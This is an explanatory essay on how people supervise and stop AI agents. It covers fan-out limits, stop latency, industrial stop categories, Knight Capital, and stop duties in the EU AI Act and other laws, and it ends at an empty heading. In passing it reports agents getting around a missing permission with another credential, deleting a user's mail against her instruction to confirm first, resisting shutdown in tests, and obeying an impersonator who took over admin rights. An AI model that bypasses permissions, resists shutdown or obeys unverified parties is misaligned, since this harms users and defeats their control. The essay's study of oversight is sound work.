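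A person who watches one agent, has a clear alarm and has no task except pressing stop is in a position like the crane driver's, but most watchers are not. In the studies of people overseeing agents, the signal was often ambiguous, and many users had other work to do. Even the crane driver's exemption removes only the 30-minute minimum, and a deletion that takes two seconds would still finish before anyone could press stop.

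The credit given to operators in chemical plants, which assumes they fail one time in ten, would also be generous for most people watching AI agents. In the trace experiment, people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers, nearly half. A user whose careless instruction caused an agent's error would get no credit for noticing it. Bridges and colleagues allow no credit for unfamiliar errors, and many agent errors are of that kind.

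But ONR's stated reason for the 30-minute rule, that a hurried operator will make things worse, applies less well to agents. Shutting down a plant is expensive and must be done in stages, whereas someone who can only pause an agent will usually do little damage by pausing it needlessly. That is a good reason to let people stop agents early, even if the company can't count on them to do so. It also means there is no particular reason to use 30 minutes for software.

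Automatic protection is also harder to build for agents. A reactor's designers can list the main faults in advance and choose the pressure or temperature at which the protection system acts. An automatic halt for an agent could likewise respond to a delete command, but no instrument reading shows that a price came from the wrong column. Unlike a burst pipe, an agent may also find a way around the safety system, as the PocketOS agent did with a missing permission.

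Staffing differs too. The groups in the study by Beare and colleagues had four or five people for one reactor, and the usual crew was two or three. By contrast, one person is often responsible for several AI agents at once.

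## How many agents can one person supervise?

Engineers have worked on this question since the 1960s, first with mechanical arms and later with robots and drones. They call the number of machines one person can supervise at once "fan-out". Published fan-out figures measure how many machines a person can keep busy, which is often more than the person can keep from doing damage. With some agents, a person can't prevent damage even when supervising only one.

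### From movements to goals

The theory began with teleoperation, which means controlling a machine from a distance, such as an arm on the seabed or in space. Signal delay makes this hard. If the picture arrives three seconds late, an operator who keeps moving the arm is reacting to where it was three seconds earlier, and overshoots. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, inserted delays between an operator's controls and a remote manipulator. Most operators independently learned to make a movement, wait to see the result, and then make the next one.

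With this "move-and-wait" strategy, the lost time depends on how often the operator waits. A task that takes 20 seconds without delay takes about 50 seconds if it needs ten three-second waits. An operator who makes longer movements waits less often but has more to correct when one goes wrong.

Move-and-wait works because the arm holds still while the operator waits. A person watching an AI agent also lags behind, because reading is slow, but the agent goes on to its next tool call. It stops and waits for the person only at an approval gate.

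In 1967 Ferrell and the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed a way to wait less often. The operator would give the remote machine a goal, and a computer at the far end would work out the movements using its own sensors, without the delay. They called this supervisory control because it resembles the way a manager delegates to a subordinate. In a system at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt, and had a button to stop it. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met too much resistance, the nut was still on and the arm turned it again.

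*Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (Sheridan, 2021) divides the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer how to do it, monitoring the computer while it runs, intervening if something goes wrong, and learning from the experience. Planning and learning happen away from the running machine, so only monitoring and intervening are under time pressure.

People who use agents often give them very little instruction. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* describes users who compress what they want into a brief prompt and leave much of the task unspecified. It cites studies in which language models made consequential design choices in charts and users didn't notice. If an agent makes a bad choice about something the prompt left out, the user has to catch it while monitoring, when there is less time.

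### Ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a scale for how a person and a computer can divide authority. The most widely quoted version comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, the person decides and acts |
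| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| **6** | **Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

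An approval gate is at level 5. A coding agent that runs commands without asking and lists each one on the screen is at level 7, even if the user has a stop button, because a fast command finishes before the user reads it and the button can only prevent later ones.

At level 6, the designer chooses how long the person has to intervene. A level 7 agent has no such setting, so the person has only until harm occurs, however soon that is.

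A single level is too coarse to describe a whole system, so the 2000 paper rates four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent might reasonably read files at level 7 and send payments at level 5.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with how long a person can ignore a robot. Neglect time runs until the robot's performance falls below an acceptable level, for example because it has reached an obstacle and stopped. Interaction time is what the person then needs to get it working again, most of which is thinking. Each robot therefore goes through a repeating cycle of neglect and interaction, and it takes up this share of the person's time:

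attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is the number of these shares that fit into one person's time:

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that can be neglected for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of interaction takes up one sixth of a person's time, so one person can supervise six robots, a fan-out of 6. During the 10 minutes, the person spends 2 minutes on each of the other five, and then the first robot needs help again. A car can be neglected for almost no time, so its fan-out is about 1.

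At a fan-out of 6, the person is busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below 70% would limit the person to four robots.

Robots also don't take turns. Two may need help at once, or one may need help without the person noticing. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

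fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits 3 minutes, the fan-out falls from 6 to 10 / 5 + 1 = 3. The formula counts waiting as time the person is busy. That makes sense when nobody has noticed a robot's problem, but it is too strict when robots wait in a queue. The person is then already working on another robot, so the formula counts those minutes twice.

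Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that fan-out also ignores false alarms. If false alarms took another minute of attention per robot in each 12-minute cycle, the person could manage four robots instead of six.

### Experiments with robots and drones

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the measure in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze for targets. In each test, eight people competed for prize money, because earlier participants with nothing to win had often made little effort. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average.

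| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and carries on | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Smarter robots, an easier maze and a better display all raised the fan-out. The formula also predicts that interaction time should be about the same for all three robots, because they had the same controls. That held on the large screen, but on the small one the simplest robot took noticeably more effort than the other two.

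Fan-out fell as the robots got faster. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out dropped from 2.5 to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. The total distance covered per minute (speed times the number of active robots) rose by only about 5%, because the robots had already been waiting for instructions and the extra speed mostly made them wait more. Robots that could bounce off obstacles gained more from speed, but making them five times as fast increased the distance only 1.8 times.

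Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting a robot run without a person until it got stuck. This overestimated how long people left robots alone, because users redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust it. Redirecting robots early is good supervision for safety, but it lowers the fan-out.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with some flying experience, each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Three worked from a table of times, three from a graphical timeline, and three from a timeline with warnings and suggestions. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed this within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on the scale.

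Drones waited 82 seconds on average while the operator solved a problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised that they needed attention. Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, with the smallest reduction in the group with the veto. The computer had taken over only arming and firing, and the operators still had to notice everything else, such as a drone flying into a threat area.

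The suggestions backfired, as operators who received them became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Each group had only three people, so the differences between displays are uncertain. But under both light and heavy workloads, most of the waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed, so a faster way to give commands would have helped little.

### Estimates for language-model agents

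Recent research on language-model agents has measured the components of fan-out more often than fan-out itself. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to measuring it directly. In that study, an agent playing a crafting game asked a person for help after a set number of failures. On a difficult task, making a stone pickaxe, raising that number from one to three cut human participation from nearly 30% to 10%. If participation is comparable to attention demand, one person could support three such agents at the first setting and ten at the second. On an easier task, the agent still succeeded every time when it was allowed up to five failures. However, failures in a game do little harm, while an agent with access to a live database might cause irreversible damage the first time it fails.

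*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* gives two figures for the time people spent intervening, 23.9 and 13.8 seconds. Both are short, but a person also has to spend time watching for a reason to intervene. Users' average rating of whether the agent saved them time was a neutral 4.05, and it rose to 5.25 with a version that involved them only when needed.

The logs of Zhu and colleagues and the trace experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues together give a rough fan-out for agents whose work somebody checks. An average request takes 4.3 minutes and judging the answer takes 3.9 minutes, so the fan-out is 4.3 / 3.9 + 1, or about 2. A person who spent only 24 seconds on each result could run nearly twelve agents, but would hardly be checking their work. The two measurements come from different kinds of task, so the estimate shows only how strongly fan-out depends on checking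 time.

Half of the requests also finished in well under a minute, which leaves little time to turn to another agent, remember what it was doing and find a mistake. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* similarly criticizes existing oversight tools, which are generally designed for users with the time and motivation for a deliberate inspection.

### Neglect time and time to harm

Olsen and Wood's robots never crashed, so neglecting one meant only that less work got done. An AI agent can be working well by the usual measures at the moment it deletes the wrong storage volume. For safety, the time an agent would take to cause harm therefore limits how long a supervisor can neglect it.

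Suppose a person checks several agents in rotation. In the worst case, one of them shows the first sign of trouble just after the person has moved on, and the sign then goes unseen until the person has checked all the others. To stop the agent in time, the person needs

(number of agents − 1) × time per check + intervention time < time to harm

which gives

number of agents < (time to harm − intervention time) / time per check + 1

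This has the same form as fan-out, with the time per check in place of interaction time, and the time to harm minus the intervention time in place of neglect time.

Suppose intervening takes 25 seconds, as in the earlier example, and each check takes 20 seconds. If the time to harm is two minutes, the limit is 5.75, so one person can supervise five agents. If it is 40 seconds, one person can supervise only one. If it is two seconds, as in the invented deletion run, the limit is below zero, so even someone who never looks away can't supervise a single agent. In the renewal notice example, a company that could tolerate about thirty wrong notices would have five minutes, and one person could supervise 14 such agents.

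These figures are optimistic because they assume that the person recognises every problem and that no two agents go wrong at once. For very large numbers of agents, though, rough figures are enough. One round of 20-second checks on the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test would have taken one person six hours and 40 minutes.

Fan-out uses average times, but the limit on safe supervision depends on the shortest time in which an agent's permissions allow it to do serious harm. An agent may run safely for ten minutes at a stretch on nearly every task and still be able to delete a database in two seconds, and its supervisor can't know in advance which task will go wrong. If the harm can happen too fast for a person to stop it, the number of agents that person can safely supervise is zero. A better display can't raise that number, but removing the permission to delete volumes can.

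### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A high fan-out requires machines that rarely need help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who rarely have to step in become worse at it. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often including the hardest part. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

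People monitor badly when almost nothing happens. To take over, they need skills that fade without practice and a current understanding of the process, which someone controlling it by hand would already have. An experienced operator may therefore face an unusual failure with a beginner's skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

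She also saw that it is hard to supervise a computer that decides faster than a person or takes more into account, because the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Some participants in the trace experiments similarly judged the agent by whether its process looked reasonable.

### Bainbridge's argument applied to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, extend this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve actions, judge their safety and foresee their consequences while keeping track of a long, fast-moving record. Under that load, people rely on shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers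 assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The evidence that people use shortcuts is stronger than the evidence that overseeing agents permanently damages their skills. For the second claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI. One study, which the paper calls initial evidence, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing essays also differs from supervising an agent.

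In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers did much better than beginners, so losing programming skill would probably make people worse overseers. But experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so there was no sign that using agents had already weakened participants' programming skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve summaries that are confident and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them, later agents will produce more such summaries, and users will scrutinise them even less. The paper presents this as a risk but doesn't measure it.

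Its proposals fall into six groups:

- **Friction:** users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question about their assumptions before approving.
- **Decision design:** the agent asks only about actions that need human judgement, and presents related changes together.
- **Behavioural monitoring:** the employer checks whether reviews are getting shorter, or plants known errors to see whether the overseer catches them.
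- **Training:** overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Scheduling:** they take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long watches.
- **Role design:** the overseer has the necessary expertise and doesn't benefit from approving the work.

Planted errors seem especially useful because they measure how often a person recognises a problem, which incident reports can't do. The paper acknowledges that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measurements. It presents its proposals as a combination but doesn't test that combination on people who oversee agents.

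One objection is that people will adapt to supervising agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow as they happen. This difference would make adapting harder, but it doesn't rule it out. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is consistent with some adaptation.

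According to the paper, better explanations and logs would only partly solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely and explanations can be wrong. Better logs also don't reduce the fatigue of a long session.

Several of the proposals take up the overseer's time. If recording a view and answering questions raised interaction time from 2 minutes to 4, the fan-out in the original example would fall from 6 to 3.5. A company that judges its staff by how many agents each runs has a reason to skip those steps, so Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

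## What happens between pressing stop and the agent having stopped?

The examples so far have used a stop latency (the time the agent's effects continue after a stop command) of five seconds. That is reasonable for an agent that does one thing at a time on one computer. But many agents also start background jobs, hand work to other agents and send requests to outside services, and any of these may continue after the screen shows that the agent has stopped.

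### The path of a stop command

The command first has to reach the program that runs the model. That program can end the run by not carrying out any further tool calls. The model may still be generating text in its provider's data centre, but that text has no effect unless a program acts on it.

A tool call that is already running is harder to stop. If the program checks for a stop command only between calls, the user has to wait for the current call to end. Judging by the logs of Zhu and colleagues, about half of stop commands sent at random moments would arrive during a call that lasts more than a minute. The program could kill the call instead, which is quicker but may leave the call's work half done.

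The other parts need stop commands of their own. The times here are invented, for an agent that has one of each part running.

| Part | When the stop command arrives | When its effects cease |
|---|---|---|
| Program that runs the model | 1 second | 1 second |
| Shell command in progress | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Sub-agent | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Background script | Never | 10 minutes, when it finishes |
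| Mail service with 200 queued messages | Never | 20 minutes, when the queue is empty |

The screen might show "stopped" after one second, but the stop latency is 20 minutes, because the slowest part determines it.

In the earlier example of 300 renewal notices, the agent sent each e-mail itself, so halting it after 25 seconds kept 297 e-mails from going out. If it had given a mailing service the whole list in one call, with the same ten-second spacing, halting the agent would not have stopped any e-mails. The user would have had to log in to the service and cancel the queue.

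### What OpenClaw's stop commands reach

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps. Its documentation describes separate ways to stop the current run and a background process. A user can abort the current run by sending one of the listed phrases, such as "stop" or "please stop", as a message by itself. To stop a background process, the user has to ask the agent to run a separate kill command, which is a problem if the agent itself has gone wrong.

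OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* explains that each sub-agent runs in the background in its own session, and that users can kill one or all of them with a command. An ordinary abort that doesn't name a particular run leaves sub-agents running. The /stop command reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, though OpenClaw warns that some cleanup may still be unfinished when the stop is acknowledged. These counts are more useful than a button that only turns grey, because they show the user when there is something left to stop.

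According to the how-to site All Things How, /stop ends only the agent's session, and a separate command stops the Gateway, the underlying program. People often confuse the two commands when a run seems to hang. Neither command can withdraw a request that an outside service has already accepted.

### The deleted e-mails

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that OpenClaw had been deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. This is the inbox case that Wang and colleagues recorded. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she had told the agent to confirm before acting and had tested it on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one, which was much larger. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran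 Amok*, Yue believes the volume of mail triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limits. Compaction apparently dropped her instruction to ask first.

She had noticed the problem, understood it and decided to act, so the failure was in the stop itself. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* describes her first attempt, "do not do that", and several variations on "stop", but not the word by itself. Someone told her on X that a bare "stop" would have aborted the run, and that she might have needed to send it several times if tasks had queued up. OpenClaw's list of abort phrases now includes "do not do that", but it isn't clear whether it did in February.

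If the program recognises a phrase as a stop command, it ends the run itself. Otherwise, it passes the message to the model as ordinary text. The model may not see the message until it finishes the current task, and may not follow it. Nobody has published a log showing which of these happened to Yue's messages.

She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the machine. The stop latency therefore included the time she took to run across the house.

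Accounts of the damage vary, though all of them go back to Yue's own posts. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports more than 200 deleted messages, while a speaker quoted by Ahmed said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" the emails. The screenshots that Willison (2026) describes include a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. If the messages only went to the trash, Yue could probably have restored them.

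### Stopping the program instead of the model

Killing the processes worked because it removed the program that carried out the model's commands. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so people can halt it whatever text the model produces, for example by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. This is especially important because models have resisted shutdown in some tests. A dependable stop therefore has to act on credentials and connections outside the model, where the agent can't change them.

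Yue might have stopped the agent from her phone by withdrawing its access to her mail account, but this doesn't always work immediately. On some services, access tokens keep working until they expire, often for about an hour, even after the owner withdraws permission. An agent may also find another credential, as the one at PocketOS did, so revoking only the token it was given may not stop it.

### Three ways to stop a machine

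Engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping factory machines. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories in EN 60204-1, a standard for machines' electrical equipment. The software counterparts in the last column are an analogy and not part of the standard.

| Category | Machine | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Kill every process and cut off credentials and network access at once |
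| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | Refuse new calls, finish or undo the current one, stop sub-agents and background jobs, then cut off access |
| 2 | The machine stops under power, and the power stays on | Pause the agent but keep its session and credentials so that it can resume |

Category 1 suits machines that an abrupt stop would damage. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a high-speed printing press, which slows gradually to protect its plates and paper. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, says that categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger but category 2 is not.

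The stop button in a chat window is often close to a category 2 stop. It ends the current run, but the agent keeps its access and is ready for the next message. This is fine for correcting an agent that has misunderstood its task, but it's a poor way to stop one that is deleting data, especially if background jobs are still running with the same credentials.

Machinery engineers also treat an emergency stop as secondary protection. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* classes it as a complementary measure because it doesn't prevent people from being exposed to the hazard.

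### Stopping halfway through a data migration

Stopping an agent immediately can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is converting 10,000 prices in a shop's database from pounds to pence, at 100 a second, and will then set the shop's software to read pence. Someone gets nervous and stops it after 60 seconds, leaving 6,000 prices in pence and 4,000 in pounds.

The software still reads every price as pounds, so a £20 book that the agent has converted costs £2,000. If someone switched the software to pence, a £20 book that the agent hasn't reached would cost 20 pence. Restarting the conversion from the beginning would multiply the 6,000 converted prices by 100 a second time. If the agent had run for another 40 seconds, every price would have been correct.

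A database transaction can prevent this by making all the changes take effect together at the end, so a stop before then discards them. But long transactions can block other users, so engineers often save large changes in batches. With batches of 500, the agent could make a category 1 stop, finishing the current batch within five seconds and recording how far it had got. The prices would still be in a mixture of pounds and pence, but someone could safely resume or reverse the conversion.

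Waiting is better only if the remaining work is sound. If the agent were overwriting the prices with zeros, another 40 seconds would ruin the remaining 4,000. The person pressing stop may not know whether the work is sound, so the program should be able to stop safely partway through without asking them.

### Safe states

A stopped system is in a safe state only if it does no further harm. For an agent, that means no process or queued job is still working on the task, the data is usable, and any protection the agent switched off is back on. For example, if an agent switches off an online shop's fraud checks for maintenance and someone stops it before it switches them back on, the shop remains exposed to fraud.

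Perez describes a railway accident in which shutting off an engine had a similar effect. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

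### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Staff at the American trading firm Knight Capital were present and could see that something was wrong, but they tried to repair the system while it was still trading, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that code on. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that stopped the old code when it had bought or sold enough shares, so once the code started, it would keep sending orders.

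In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the faulty code made more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, while handling 212 customer orders. Knight ended up having bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion in others, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight had an earlier chance to prevent all of this. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error in the old code, starting at about 8:01, nearly an hour and a half before the first faulty trade. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

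When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the faulty trades would have passed that limit in about a second. But the monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. It also couldn't stop orders by itself, although Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading.

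Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too, and they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The technicians had mistaken the new software for the cause of the problem, which is easy to do in a hurry.

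Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the trading before anyone had diagnosed the fault, but Knight had given staff no clear guidance on when to do this. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved about $410 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. Even after disconnecting, the firm could still lose money on the positions it held, which were worth billions of dollars.

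### Escalators, plants, railways and agents

Perez distinguishes four kinds of interruption by what has to happen after someone decides to stop. The simplest is stopping an escalator, where anyone can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is usually safe, but someone still has to press it. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

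A process plant needs trained operators and a fixed shutdown sequence, because closing the wrong valve can cause an explosion. Many plants are designed so that losing power or signal moves them towards a safe state. Short-lived credentials could similarly end an agent's access unless someone renewed them.

On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so people have to coordinate. A passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little response. The alarm had worked, but no one told them, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. A user who presses stop and sees no response might likewise start pulling cables while the agent is in the middle of a migration.

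Agents can combine all of these difficulties because their work may span several companies. The developer, the company using the agent and the cloud provider can each stop part of that work, but perhaps none can stop all of it. In July, for example, Hugging Face could defend only its own systems. Perez doesn't treat the four kinds as a simple ranking, since a plant and a railway are hard to stop for different reasons.

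Unlike an escalator's stop button, an agent's stop command also needs a check on who is giving it. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Checking identity adds to the stop latency unless the owner is already logged in on a device within reach.

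## Does a legal duty to provide a stop button give real control?

When Summer Yue's agent ignored her messages, she had to run across the house to stop it. A working stop command would have made that unnecessary. The European Union has passed a law requiring companies to provide one for some AI systems, and other countries have adopted or proposed related duties. But a company might be able to comply with these laws by putting a button on a screen, even if pressing it doesn't prevent anything.

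### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

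Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One is to understand what the system can and can't do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists the other four: stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For stopping, Article 14(4)(e) requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state or limit how long the halt may take.

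Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation or person using the system for work, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must promptly inform the provider or distributor and the national authority, and "suspend the use of that system".

Suppose a company uses an agent to read job applications and send rejections, one every ten seconds. A recruiter sees a rejection that makes no sense and presses stop. With the usual intervention time of 25 seconds, three e-mails have gone out by then. The button exists because of Article 14(4)(e). The next day the company discovers that the agent rejects everyone with a foreign degree, about 50 people a day. Stopping one run is no longer enough, and Article 26(5) requires the company to suspend the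 agent. Suspending it after one day instead of thirty spares 1,450 applicants and doesn't require anyone to react within seconds.

### Dates, guidance and scope

Neither duty applies yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists the delay. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

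Companies also lack detailed guidance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European standard covering human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a working draft in early 2026, due for completion in the last quarter of the year. Once the EU has adopted such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, but it is only a national guide.

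Many agents fall outside Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while an ordinary coding agent mainly has to meet transparency rules. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was a coding agent, so Article 14 probably wouldn't have required it to have a stop button even if the duty had been in force. It probably wouldn't have required one in the invented runs with the storage volume and the renewal notices either.

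### Stop duties in other laws

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The share is low partly because thirteen of the forty are closely similar American state laws about companion chatbots. If they counted as one, the figure would be seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out rules for particular activities, such as traffic codes, some of which let authorities take automated vehicles off the road.

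Even so, only three of the seven, the AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a running system. The other four, from California, China and South Korea, suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. California's law, for instance, gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labels that mark AI-generated content.

| Law | Who can stop the system or order a stop | When | Status in October 2026 |
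|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person assigned to oversee it | Whenever that person decides | Applies from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | When it has reason to see a risk | Applies from December 2027 |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and the competent authority | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
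| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |

In South Korea, a government agency could order an emergency shutdown that a company has no way to perform. The agency can require a company to activate its shutdown function, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the function. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how it might work.

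The American bill introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the government order a response in proportion to the incident (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Perez adds that the bill would make developers preserve the model and its records after a stop, which no other American proposal does.

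The US government has already had AI models withdrawn without a stop-button law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. Cutting off access worked, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the evidence justified it. Perez uses the case to argue that stopping AI is at least as much a legal problem as a technical one.

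### The argument that the duty is nominal

Legal scholars and social scientists have criticised human oversight for years, mostly in settings other than AI agents. Together with the evidence on reaction times, their criticisms suggest the following argument:

1. An agent can do harm before a person can stop it.
2. Even when there is time, the person watching often fails to notice the problem.
3. Regulators, companies and users nevertheless take the button as proof that somebody is in control.
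4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the watcher.

If all four are true, a legal duty to provide a stop button gives control in name only. It might even do harm, because a company could use the button to justify giving the agent permissions it should not have.

### Whether the harm comes first

Requiring a better button would not have changed the outcome of either invented run. If the stop latency fell from five seconds to one, the watcher's intervention time would fall from 25 seconds to 21. The agent would still delete the database in two seconds, and three wrong renewal notices would still go out. With no button at all, though, all 300 notices might go out. A duty to provide a working stop is therefore valuable for harm that accumulates at this rate, even if the stop is slow, but it would not help prevent the deletion.

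Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to intervene. By contrast, Regulation 157 normally gives a driver ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop itself, and nuclear regulators don't count on operators to act in the first half hour. A provider could argue that any agent with a working stop button satisfies Article 14(4)(e). A regulator could answer that nobody can effectively oversee a deletion that takes two seconds, so the system fails Article 14(1) even with a stop button. The regulator's reading fits the wording better, since the button is one means of achieving effective oversight. But no authority has had to decide the question yet, and the regulator's argument would be harder to win if a draft standard also left out times.

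### Whether watchers notice

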